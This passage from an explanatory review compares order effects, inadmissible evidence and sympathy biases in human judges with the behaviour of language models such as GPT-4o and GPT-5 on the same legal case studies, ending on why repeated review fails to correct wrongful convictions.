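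The gap was largest, at 29% of the scale, in a drugs case. Police had found a powder on Mateusz S., a quick test indicated amphetamine, and he confessed to buying some. A laboratory then found that the powder was a different mixture, which was not on the list of banned substances. The order should hardly matter here, since the laboratory result shows that the quick test and the confession were mistaken. Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the evidence conflict so sharply that even a slight preference for the latest information produces a large gap. They found no gap in a case about a stolen phone, where the two parts differed mainly on whether one person or two had taken it.

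The legal professionals came from the first author's network. They read the cases at home, so nobody could check that they read the parts in order. However, the researchers found the same order effect when they repeated the experiment with 52 supervised psychology students.

### The same cases on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave English translations of the six cases to two OpenAI models, both now superseded. Each model produced 720 final ratings, compared with 715 from the people in Poland. The models started a new session for each case and had to answer with a bare number. The average final ratings were:

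| | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One rating, at the end** | | | |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| **Ratings halfway and at the end** | | | |
| People | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both models showed a recency effect. GPT-4o's was at least as large as the human one, and GPT-5.2's was at most about a third as large. The computer picked the cases at random, so each average covers a slightly different mix, and a difference as small as 0.23 is imprecise. GPT-5.2's recency effect was still clear overall after the researchers adjusted for this.

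Moving the incriminating part to the end also puts it next to the question, so the models may just give more weight to nearby text. Bessis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that later statements in ordinary writing often update or conclude earlier ones. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) similarly reports that models choosing between conflicting sources were generally better at following the newer source when it also came later in the prompt. Gemma models hardly reacted to the order, while some Qwen3 models did. Most models found it harder to follow the more reliable source than the newer one. This is worrying for cases like the one about the powder, where the laboratory test deserves more weight because it is more reliable, not because it came later.

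### What a provisional rating does

Asking people for a rating halfway through the evidence more than doubled the order effect. It lowered their final ratings when the exonerating part came last (from 4.54 to 4.00) and raised them when the incriminating part came last (from 5.38 to 5.77). White, Pothos and Jarrett, in *The cost of asking*, call this pattern the evaluation bias, in which rating one item makes people rate an opposite item that follows more extremely.

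People who had just rated a defendant's guilt at 8 gave lower final ratings than people who had not given an earlier rating, whereas anchoring would have made their final ratings higher. Wojciechowski and colleagues explain this with probability rules borrowed from quantum physics, in which answering a question changes the state of mind that the next piece of evidence acts on. In ordinary probability theory, writing down an estimate need not change anything. As evidence for the quantum account, they report that cases with a larger order effect also tended to have a larger evaluation bias, but they call this preliminary because they had only six cases.

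GPT-4o behaved differently from people. Giving a halfway rating raised its final guilt rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. A court that used such a model to screen a case early and assess it again later would therefore get higher guilt ratings, on average, than one that asked only once. With GPT-5.2, a halfway rating raised the final rating by 0.33 points when the incriminating part came last and hardly changed it otherwise.

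Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own earlier output. This could explain the rise when the incriminating part came first, because the halfway rating would have been high. It does not explain the larger rise when the exonerating part came first, because that halfway rating was presumably low and should have lowered the final one. The extra question may itself have had an effect. The researchers could have tested this by asking something unrelated to guilt halfway, but they did not.

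### Three instructions that did little

Bessis and colleagues then tried three changes to the general instructions. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, the second to take its time and reason carefully, and the third to be ready to justify its rating from details of the case. They ran 720 trials of each instruction on each model. Without these changes, the order effect, averaged over trials with and without a halfway rating, was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2.

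| Instruction | Change in GPT-4o's order effect | Change in GPT-5.2's order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Act as a legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Reason carefully | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Be ready to justify the rating | −0.16 | +0.39 |

Only two of these changes are too large to attribute to chance. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about a fifth, and telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating nearly doubled its order effect. No instruction stopped GPT-4o's ratings from rising after a halfway rating. In GPT-5.2, the expert and justification instructions increased the effect of a halfway rating.

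The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not write out their reasoning. The researchers left out prompts that ask for written reasoning because these would have added intermediate steps to an experiment about intermediate steps. Such prompts might work better, but the study did not test them.

### Why a first impression can lose

A recency effect does not rule out confirmation bias, because the two errors can occur together and partly cancel each other. Suppose the odds of guilt start even, the incriminating evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8, and the later exonerating evidence has a ratio of 1/8. The odds should end even.

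- A judge with confirmation bias discounts the exonerating evidence, treats its ratio as 1/4 and ends at 2 to 1 (67%).
- A judge who has half forgotten the incriminating evidence treats its ratio as 4 and ends at 1 to 2 (33%).
- A judge who makes both mistakes ends at even odds, which is the right answer.

An experiment that varies only the order of the evidence measures the net effect of that order. The Polish participants may therefore have discounted evidence that contradicted their first impression and still given more weight to what they read last.

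Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, found signs of both tendencies in one experiment. They gave 332 people an invented case about a theft from a company safe and showed them each fact only once. Halfway through, about half of the participants had to say which verdict they were leaning towards, and were told that this did not commit them.

| Order of the evidence | Convicted, when not asked halfway | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted, when asked halfway |
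|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 28% | 60% | 33% |
| Alternating | 41% | 27% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 55% | 12% | 58% |

Of the people who saw the incriminating evidence first, most leaned towards guilty at the halfway point, but that group was the least likely to convict. Asking people which way they leaned made no detectable difference to their verdicts. In an earlier run with 221 people, later evidence also had more influence on estimates of the probability of guilt, although the difference in verdicts could have been due to chance.

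Within each order, however, people who had leaned towards guilty later put the probability of guilt about 24 percentage points higher than people who had leaned the other way. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, describe another study in which students' tentative verdicts predicted their final ones. This is weak evidence that an early verdict influences later judgement because, as in the Swedish detention experiment, those who leaned towards guilt may have been easier to convince from the start.

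The participants in the theft experiment had also rated similar facts in everyday situations before they saw the case. After the verdict, they rated the evidence again, and their ratings had moved towards the verdict by about 5% of the scale. So people reinterpreted the evidence to fit their verdict, but the verdict depended more on the later evidence than on the earlier.

### Commitment, memory and the length of the file

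Participants in the theft experiment could abandon their early leaning without consequence, whereas a detention order is an official act that puts someone in jail, so a judge may find it much harder to reverse. An earlier ruling can also affect a later case. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), people generally granted an application in a scenario about multiple sclerosis when they saw it first, but tended to refuse it if they had already ruled on a scenario about depression, which they also tended to refuse. They may have wanted to treat similar cases alike, which the law usually encourages. To show that commitment matters, though, researchers would have to compare a binding and a non-binding early decision on the same file.

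Memory may also contribute to the recency effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Costabile and Klein in which mock jurors convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came late, apparently because they remembered it better. But memory is probably not the whole explanation, because the Polish participants showed the effect even though they had the cases on paper in front of them and could reread the evidence.

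The effect of order also seems to depend on how often people judge the evidence. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people four prosecution facts and four defence facts about a child's death. Those who judged the case after every fact put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution's facts came last and 48% when the defence's did. Those who judged it only after each set of four facts showed no detectable difference. In a follow-up, 93 people judged the first set fact by fact and the second as a whole. Their average was 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance.

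Qiao and Lagnado consider two theories. In the belief-adjustment model, people revise their opinion after each item, so the latest item counts for more. In the story model, people fit all the evidence into one coherent account, so the order of the two sides should matter little. Judges seem more likely to form their opinion step by step when they hear live testimony than when they can read a written file as a whole. But the Polish participants who gave a single rating at the end also gave later evidence more weight. Only 78 people judged whole sets, which may have been too few to detect an effect of that size.

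Real cases are also much longer. The Polish participants finished all their cases in 20 to 50 minutes, while a criminal trial in Poland can go on for years. A judge who has already heard 200 pieces of evidence may give the next one little weight, which would favour early evidence, but none of these experiments tested that. Polish judges also read a file that the prosecutor prepares before the trial, so their first impression is probably of guilt. Recency would then help the defendant, while sticking to the first impression would hurt them.

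### Studies that find primacy

Several older experiments found that early evidence counts for more. Engel and colleagues list one in which mock jurors convicted more often when the strongest witness statements came first, and another in which an early opening statement by the defence led to more acquittals, especially if it came before the prosecution's. An opening statement tells jurors what to look for, which may give it more influence than evidence in the same position. In a study of ambiguous evidence, people who enjoy thinking hard were influenced more by an explanation that came before the evidence, and other people more by one that came after. No single feature separates all the studies that found a primacy effect from those that found a recency effect.

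Researchers who expect early evidence to have the most influence sometimes find that late evidence does. For *Law and order effects*, Maegherman and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case and found that, contrary to their prediction, late evidence had the most influence, at least on the students' ratings of how likely the suspect was to be guilty. Qiao and Lagnado report that the effect did not extend to convictions.

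Wu cites a well-known estimate from jury research that around 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks. Even if that is accurate, it does not prove a primacy effect. If most cases are strong, the opening remarks and the evidence will point the same way, and most jurors would reach the same verdict whichever they heard first.

Language models can also show primacy, especially when they have already learned an answer in training. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested models on questions where the documents in the prompt disagreed. The models were less likely to abandon their learned answer when a document that supported it came first. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 presumably had not learned an answer to Krzysztof B.'s case, which may be why the last part of the case influenced them more.

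### Who speaks last

Legal systems differ on who addresses the court last before the verdict. In US federal trials, the prosecution speaks last, in reply to the defence, while in Germany the defendant has the right to the last word. Engel and colleagues argue from their results that the German rule better protects the presumption of innocence. That goes beyond what they tested, since they varied the order of the evidence, not of the closing speeches. In the manslaughter experiment with German law students, the order of the two sentencing demands made no detectable difference. Arguments about facts may work differently from sentencing demands, but the last speaker may not always have the advantage.

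### Averaging over both orders

A court that uses a language model can run the file in both orders and average the answers, which keeps the clerk's choice of order from affecting the result. Eight separate facts can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so the court would average the answers from a random sample of them.

Averaging a model's ratings over both orders of the evidence removes the order effect, but the average can still be wrong. GPT-4o's average was 4.16 when it rated each case once and 5.14 when it also gave a rating halfway through. These averages differ by almost a point, so at least one must be wrong.

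The theft case shows how large the remaining error can be. Engel and colleagues calculated that the evidence made the defendant's guilt more than 99.9% probable. Among the participants who gave a leaning, the average estimated probability of guilt ranged from 53% to 64%, depending on the order of the evidence. Averaging over the three orders would remove that 11-point difference, which is noise in the terms of the burglary example. It would leave the shared bias, with an average of 59%, still about 40 points too low.

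Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found the same kind of problem in seven open-weight language models. The models watched a series of coin flips and predicted the next one. Models sometimes prefer whichever answer comes first in a list, so the researchers asked each question with the options in every position and averaged the results. If someone knows nothing about the coin beforehand, the right estimate of the chance of heads is:

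(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 8 heads in 10 flips, the correct estimate for heads is 9 ÷ 12 = 75%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Averaging cancelled the models' preference for a position but could not correct how they learned from the flips. These were older models of modest size, so newer ones may do better.

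An accurate model can still be inconsistent. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how much a model's belief changed when a strong piece of evidence came first instead of later. The model with the most accurate probabilities in its group also had the largest position effect, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 56%. A court therefore has to test accuracy and consistency separately. A large difference between the two orders is a useful warning that a person should look at the case, but a small difference does not mean that the answer is right.

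A person can't judge a case in both orders and average the results, because they remember the case. Wojciechowski and colleagues tried this with their 52 students, who judged the same cases again three weeks later with the names changed. Many recognised the cases, and the effect of the halfway rating disappeared, although the order effect remained. A court could instead give a written file to two judges in opposite orders, but this would take a second judge's time. It wouldn't work at a live hearing, where every judge hears the witnesses in the same order.

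Courts and expert witnesses can choose the order of evidence deliberately. Otgaar and colleagues describe a method for forensic experts, linear sequential unmasking, in which the expert starts with the evidence that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to cause bias. They asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about sexual abuse, given a video of the police interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's own statement. About 37% would read the transcript and then watch the video, and about 31% would watch the video first. Both groups would read the suspect's statement last. Some preferred the video because it was the original evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them.

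## Facts the law tells judges to ignore

Judges should give legally irrelevant information no weight, wherever it appears in the file. Some of it has no bearing on the question, such as the suspect's untrustworthy-looking face in Rassin's assault case. Some of it would help a judge find the truth, but courts exclude it for another reason. For example, courts keep privileged conversations between lawyers and clients out of evidence, even when one would settle the case, because people would tell their lawyers less if courts could use what they said.

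Judges sitting without a jury sometimes have to read inadmissible evidence in order to exclude it, and US appeal courts presume that they then disregard it. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand called the same task, when asked of jurors, a "mental gymnastic" that nobody can perform.

### Evidence the judges had excluded

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested the presumption on 265 US judges at five training conferences, using short invented cases. For each case, one group of judges read only the admissible facts. The other group also read something inadmissible, then either ruled on whether it was admissible or read a reminder that it was not. The table leaves out the judges who ruled it admissible.

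| Inadmissible information | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in failed settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in the same talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's admission to his own lawyer that his claim was baseless | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
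| Sexual history of the woman in a rape case | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's fraud conviction from 14 years earlier | Average damages for an injured arm | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a drug offender told prosecutors, who had promised not to use it | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Confession taken after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

In the third case, a consultant sued a film studio for a producer's credit that its owner had supposedly promised him over breakfast. In a taped conversation with his lawyer, he said he had been too nervous to ask for it. Judges who excluded the tape found for him about half as often as judges who had never heard of it. In the drug case, the offender had revealed that he helped his cousin make methamphetamine and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend tried out the batches. Among judges without this information,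 the researchers left out one who went below the guideline minimum of 78 months. All the others gave the minimum. Of the 13 judges who read the information and refused to count it, only six gave the minimum.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The two groups that saw no settlement demand read almost the same case, yet their average awards were $1,396,000 and $808,000, because a few very large awards can shift an average a lot. The medians differed less. Judges who saw the low demand gave a median of $500,000, compared with $600,000 for those who saw no demand, and judges who saw the high demand gave $1,000,000, compared with $700,000. The effect of the old fraud conviction was borderline, and the drug case had only about a dozen judges in each group.

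Leaving out the judges who admitted the evidence could also distort the comparison, since the remaining judges are no longer a random group. A third of the judges who heard the tape would have let the studio use it, and about a quarter would have admitted the sexual history. But judges who exclude evidence probably find it less persuasive than those who admit it, so leaving out the judges who admitted it should make the effect look smaller.

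The judges may have been able to disregard the information but used it because they thought it led to a just result. That is plausible for the tape, which suggested that the plaintiff was abusing the court. Wistrich and colleagues argue that it cannot explain the effect of the settlement demands, since no sense of justice would call for a smaller award because the injured man had asked for less. The demand does contain some information about how badly he thought he was hurt, but the rules bar judges from using it so that people can negotiate freely.

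### The confession they did ignore

The judges did disregard the confession. A man accused of robbing a shop in a ski mask had told the police where the robber threw the mask and gun, which they had not told him. Of the 54 judges who read the confession, 53 excluded it, and they convicted barely more often than judges who had not seen it. The experiment would very probably have detected an effect as large as the sexual history's, though it could easily have missed one of ten percentage points. Judges also ignored what the police found when they searched a car, in the case where Guthrie and colleagues saw no hindsight bias.

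Both cases involved constitutional rights. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that this is the reason, because judges take the privacy of talks with a lawyer just as seriously. They suggest that judges are more careful when an appeal court is likely to check the decision. A defendant can appeal against a conviction or the use of evidence from a search, but appeal courts rarely change a damages award, and the prosecution cannot normally appeal an acquittal. Even so, the threat of reversal is small. In 1990, when US federal courts held about 20,000 trials a year, appeal courts reversed only thirty verdicts for errors over evidence.

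Judges may also have compensated for what they knew by demanding stronger proof than usual before convicting. Some mock jurors do this, and in a few experiments they overcompensated, so the inadmissible evidence helped the side it would normally hurt. With two cases on one side and five on the other, any of these explanations could fit.

The researchers mainly recommend dividing the work between two judges. One would handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence, and the other would decide the case without seeing what the first excluded. This resembles the change of decision-maker that the Swedish researchers tested for detention, and it has the same drawback.

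### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

Unlike much inadmissible evidence, sympathy for one of the parties usually has no bearing on the facts. Yet Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found that it influenced judges more than the law did. They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding atrocities against civilians by supporting the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

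The researchers varied the precedent, an earlier decision of the same tribunal on the same question. Some judges read one that required no such proof, which supported the conviction, and others read one that required it, which supported reversal. They also varied the defendant. In one version he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. In the other he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors in a survey predicted that it would have more effect than the defendant's character.

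Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran gave it to GPT-4o, 25 times per version. They mostly report differences between groups, so the rates below are calculated from those differences and their statistical estimates.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges upholding conviction | Law students upholding conviction | GPT-4o upholding conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
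| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction 56% of the time and the other man's 93% of the time. GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic man's conviction slightly more often than the other man's, but the difference could be due to chance. It upheld the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent supported it and 76% of the time when the precedent did not. The students responded more strongly to the precedent, so GPT-4o did not follow it especially strictly. GPT-4o may tend to uphold the lower court's decision, since most real appeals end that way.

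Among the judges, sympathy helped the defendant a great deal when the precedent was against him but hardly at all when it was on his side. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and with only about eight judges per version, it may be due to chance. Three judges also voted to reverse the conviction although their written reasons supported upholding it. In so small a sample, three such mistakes could account for a fair part of the difference between the defendants.

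The precedent was also only persuasive, so the judges could lawfully ignore it. Posner and Saran add that a judge could arguably treat remorse as a sign of what the defendant had intended, which would make it at least partly relevant. The researchers also changed the defendant's nationality along with his character, so a judge influenced by views about Serbs and Croats would look like one influenced by remorse.

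None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it had affected their decisions. Their opinions therefore look more legalistic than their votes were, which matters for any model that learns from written judgments. GPT-4o and the students did not mention sympathy either, but it had not affected their decisions. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges.

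### Trying to make GPT-4o decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It still treated the two defendants alike, and wrote that Horvat's work for reconciliation did not lessen the severity of what he had done. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version of the case. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who looks beyond legal rules to their consequences, it upheld the conviction and offered policy reasons for the rule.

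The defendant's character did affect GPT-4o under one prompt. When asked to judge as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been right, it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran count this as a step closer to the judges, but the judges had upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often.

The trial judgment alone was too long for GPT-4o to take in at once, so it first summarised the judgment and the precedent, then decided from the summaries. Several newer models could read the full documents. In eight runs with the full documents (four models at two settings each), three favoured the likeable defendant and one showed the reverse. None of the seven runs with summaries showed either bias.

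Differences between the models are a more likely cause than the summaries, since Llama 4 Scout reacted to sympathy at both settings and Gemini 3 Pro at neither. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle personal details, but by their own description those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

### A car crash between two states

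US judges rarely handle war crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann that used a more routine case. In the original experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied after a car crash. A passenger had been severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap.

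Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Under Wyoming's rule, the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, a looser test based on the circumstances, under which judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived at the time. The passenger was the more sympathetic party in some versions and the driver in others. For example, one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

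| Court | Accident | Friends' home | Law that applies | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (full damages) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (capped) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (full damages) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (capped) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

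The judges got 32 of 61 cases (52%) right, and GPT-5 got all 200 right. Sympathy for a party did not affect the decisions of either. The judges chose the capped damages 33% of the time when the driver was the more sympathetic party and 29% of the time when the passenger was.

The judges' errors followed a pattern, however. They chose Nebraska law, which allowed full damages, in 70% of the cases where it applied and 68% of the cases where it did not. They behaved almost as if the legal question made no difference and most of them wanted the passenger to receive the full sum. Posner and Saran call this cap aversion, but they caution that the pattern is not statistically conclusive because the groups were small.

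Some errors also came from misunderstanding. The driver had moved to another state after the accident, which doesn't affect the answer. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly chose Nebraska, nine wrote that the friends lived in different states. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 errors on those cases. In a third of its errors, GPT-4o also cited the lack of a cap as a reason, which none of the 17 judges did.

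The 52% probably makes the judges look worse than they were. The Wyoming and South Dakota tests differ both in how strict they are and in which state they favour, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The South Dakota test also leaves room for argument, because the place of the injury is one of its factors and the friends' home state is only "likely" to be the right one. One judge listed the hospital, the car rental and the crash itself, all in Kansas, and concluded that Kansas law should apply. Posner and Saran are not sure this was wrong. In Wyoming, where the rule is clear, ten of 13 judges (77%) followed it, though 13 judges are too few for a precise figure.

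GPT-5 might have done well because the original study was in its training data. Posner and Saran checked by asking it where the materials came from. It could not identify the source and several times attributed them to the law professor Cass Sunstein. Posner and Saran also ran seven other models on the same files. Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed it 50% of the time, slightly less often than the judges. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the friends' home state, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Sympathy did not affect any model's decisions.

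### When departing from a rule may be good judging

Formalism is the view that judges should apply legal rules to the facts and consider nothing else. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the consequences of their decisions, and many realists think they should. By the formalist standard, GPT-5 did better than the 61 judges. A realist might say that the judges who avoided the cap were protecting a badly injured woman from an arbitrary limit, and that this discretion helps make the law tolerable.

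Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as the students did. Posner and Saran argue that if it is a better judge than the professionals, students must be too, which they find hard to accept. That argument assumes that experience makes judges better in every respect. Experienced judges may know more about the consequences of a ruling but still be worse than students at ignoring a defendant's charm.

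A realist can defend the judges in the damages cap experiment more easily than those in the war crimes experiment. A judge who thinks damages caps are unjust can apply that view to every injured person, likeable or not. Fourteen state supreme courts have openly struck down such caps, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment. In the war crimes case, the two defendants had done the same things, but one went free more often because he was sorry afterwards. Remorse may be a good reason for a shorter sentence, but it is hard to see why it should affect what the prosecution must prove.

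A realist judge could also give the real reason for a decision. Two of the Wyoming judges did so by invoking a public policy exception. The losing side could challenge that exception on appeal, but could not challenge sympathy that a judge left out of the opinion.

If one model decided every case, the inconsistency among the 61 judges would disappear, but an unjust rule would produce the same unjust result every time, with no dissenting judges to prompt a change. Posner and Saran suggest using models for low-stakes disputes that judges can settle by applying clear rules, with a human judge able to review the outcome.

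### Models that react to irrelevant facts

In both of their experiments, Posner and Saran asked the model a question of law. When other researchers asked models about guilt, character, damages and prison terms, facts that should not matter did affect the answers.

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, repeated a mock-jury experiment on a sexual assault case with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied the defendant's race and social status, whether he faced one allegation or five, and whether the accuser had waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report him. The models gave 2,304 answers.

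| | People (mock jurors) | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the probability of guilt | 58.82 out of 100 | 63.56 out of 100 |
| Guilty verdicts | 49% | 21% |
| Defendant's race | Harsher on White defendants | Harsher on White defendants |
| Five allegations instead of one | More guilt | More guilt |
| Shorter delay before reporting | Little effect | More guilt |

Race is plainly irrelevant, but not all of these facts are. Accusations from several people may be better evidence than an accusation from one, although many courts restrict such evidence because jurors give it too much weight. A long delay can affect memory, so the models' reaction to it may be more reasonable than the people's indifference. Previous research often found bias against Black defendants. Sun and colleagues chose this experiment partly because it was recent enough for the jurors and the models to have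 absorbed the same social attitudes.

The models rated guilt as more likely than people did but convicted less than half as often. These results are consistent if the models applied the criminal standard of proof strictly, since a 64% chance of guilt is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. A fact that judges must ignore can therefore raise a model's rating of guilt without changing many verdicts. It would do more harm where a court uses the rating itself, for example to rank cases for further investigation.

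*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested five models on facts about victims, defendants and witnesses, with ten runs for each version. The human figures come from earlier research by others on similar cases.

| Change to the case | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate broke a student's iPad: rise in the student's own moral rating, on a 9-point scale | 0.5 points | 0.5 to 1.9 points |
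| The employer in a discrimination case is prestigious: damages compared with an ordinary employer | 3 times | 1.6 to 3 times |
| An embezzler is a doctor and not a receptionist: change in sentence | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| An expert witness is from Ohio State and not Yale: rise in the likelihood of a death sentence, on a 10-point scale | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points |

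People and models both judged the student more favorably when her iPad had been broken, though the damage is no evidence of her character. Four of the five models showed this effect more strongly than people did. The models reacted less than people to the expert's university and, in most cases, to the employer's prestige. The human figure for damages may overstate the human bias because it comes from real cases, in which prestigious firms may differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as size.

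The same study reported that models did not penalise a woman who had first agreed to sex and then asked the man to stop, whereas people rated her character lower than that of a victim who had never agreed. But only the two ChatGPT versions rated both women, and they gave both the maximum score of 9, so the scale could not detect a small penalty. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer several of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded damages from $20 million to $325 million on the same facts.

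In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments, changed one fact at a time, and asked 16 models to sentence the defendant. The 65 types of fact they changed included the defendant's sex and ethnicity, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. After leaving out changes that might matter in law, such as changing a defendant's occupation in a bribery case, they had 177,100 versions.

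A model counted as inconsistent if changing a legally irrelevant fact changed its sentence, and as biased if the changes leaned the same way across cases. All the models showed both problems. Bias was strongest for personal characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, and procedural facts produced slightly more of it than facts about the crime. A test on this many case files can detect very small differences, so bias found in every model may not amount to many months in prison.

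They also found that models that gave more consistent answers tended to be more biased, so a court that picks the most consistent model may pick a more biased one. Models that came closer to the real judges' sentences also tended to be more biased.

### Why some models ignore these facts and others do not

Newer models seem to be better at finding and applying a rule. In the car crash case, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors, and the two weakest were older models that do not reason at length before answering. But even the weakest models ignored sympathy in that case, so that skill doesn't explain which models ignore irrelevant facts. Hu and colleagues found that a model's size and release date had no significant effect on its fairness, although the models they tested probably predate GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A court shouldn't assume that the next model will be fairer because it makes fewer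 legal errors.

The kind of question probably matters more. In the war crimes and car crash cases, the file contained legal texts that pointed to an answer, and a model could reach it without evaluating the people involved. No legal text specifies whether an embezzler should serve three years or four. When many answers are defensible, a fact that should not count can decide between them. In the judges' cases, inadmissible evidence had a similar effect on damages and close verdicts.

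This explanation fits the models better than the judges, who reacted to sympathy on a question of law and ignored a confession on a question of guilt. Even for the models it is only likely, because the researchers used different models, cases and countries. A fairer test would give one model the same case file with and without the irrelevant fact, and ask it to answer a legal question and then to choose a sentence.

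How visible a fact is may also affect whether a model ignores it. When Posner and Saran drew GPT-4o's attention to sympathy, it named Horvat's good works and dismissed them. The models also hardly reacted to a witness's university, another obvious test of prejudice. The changes to the Chinese files were small details among many other facts, and a model may use such a detail without identifying it as something to set aside. But the models reacted strongly to the broken iPad, which was just as obvious as the witness's university. Perhaps they have learned to discount prestige but not pity for a victim.

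None of these experiments gave a model inadmissible evidence, although a court that gave a model whole case files would do so routinely. The closest is Jhang's hindsight test, in which models told to set aside a known outcome slightly overcorrected, as mock jurors sometimes do. The cases that Wistrich and colleagues wrote for judges could test this directly. A court would not have to wait for the results, because it could again use separate sessions, one to rule on whether the tape is admissible and another to decide the contract case without it.

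## Why courts fail to correct wrongful convictions

Any of the errors described so far could help convict an innocent person. Legal systems try to catch such errors by having later decision-makers check earlier ones. Prosecutors review what the police found, the trial court tests what the prosecutor presents, and appeal judges can overturn the verdict. Some innocent people remain convicted despite all these checks. They depend on exoneration, the official clearing of a convicted person, which usually requires evidence that none of the checks produced.

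### The arithmetic of repeated review

Suppose 100 innocent people come under suspicion, and each of three checks catches half of the errors that reach it. If the checks are independent, meaning that an error missed by one is no harder for the next to catch, 50 people remain under suspicion after the first check, 25 after the second and 12.5 after the third.

Now suppose the first check still catches half of the errors, but each later one catches only a tenth of what is left. The checks leave 50 people, then 45, then 40.5. More than three times as many errors survive the same number of checks.

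Later checks may be this weak because reviewers trust the people before them. A prosecutor assumes that the police had good grounds, and a judge assumes that the prosecutor did. But reviewers who trust nobody will also catch fewer errors if mostly hard cases reach them. Suppose 50 of 100 wrongful cases contain an obvious flaw, which each check catches 90% of the time, and the other 50 contain a subtle one, which each check catches 10% of the time. The first check catches half of the errors, the second catches 18% of the rest, and the third catches 11% of what is left. After all three, 36.5% of the errors survive, even though no reviewer has influenced another.

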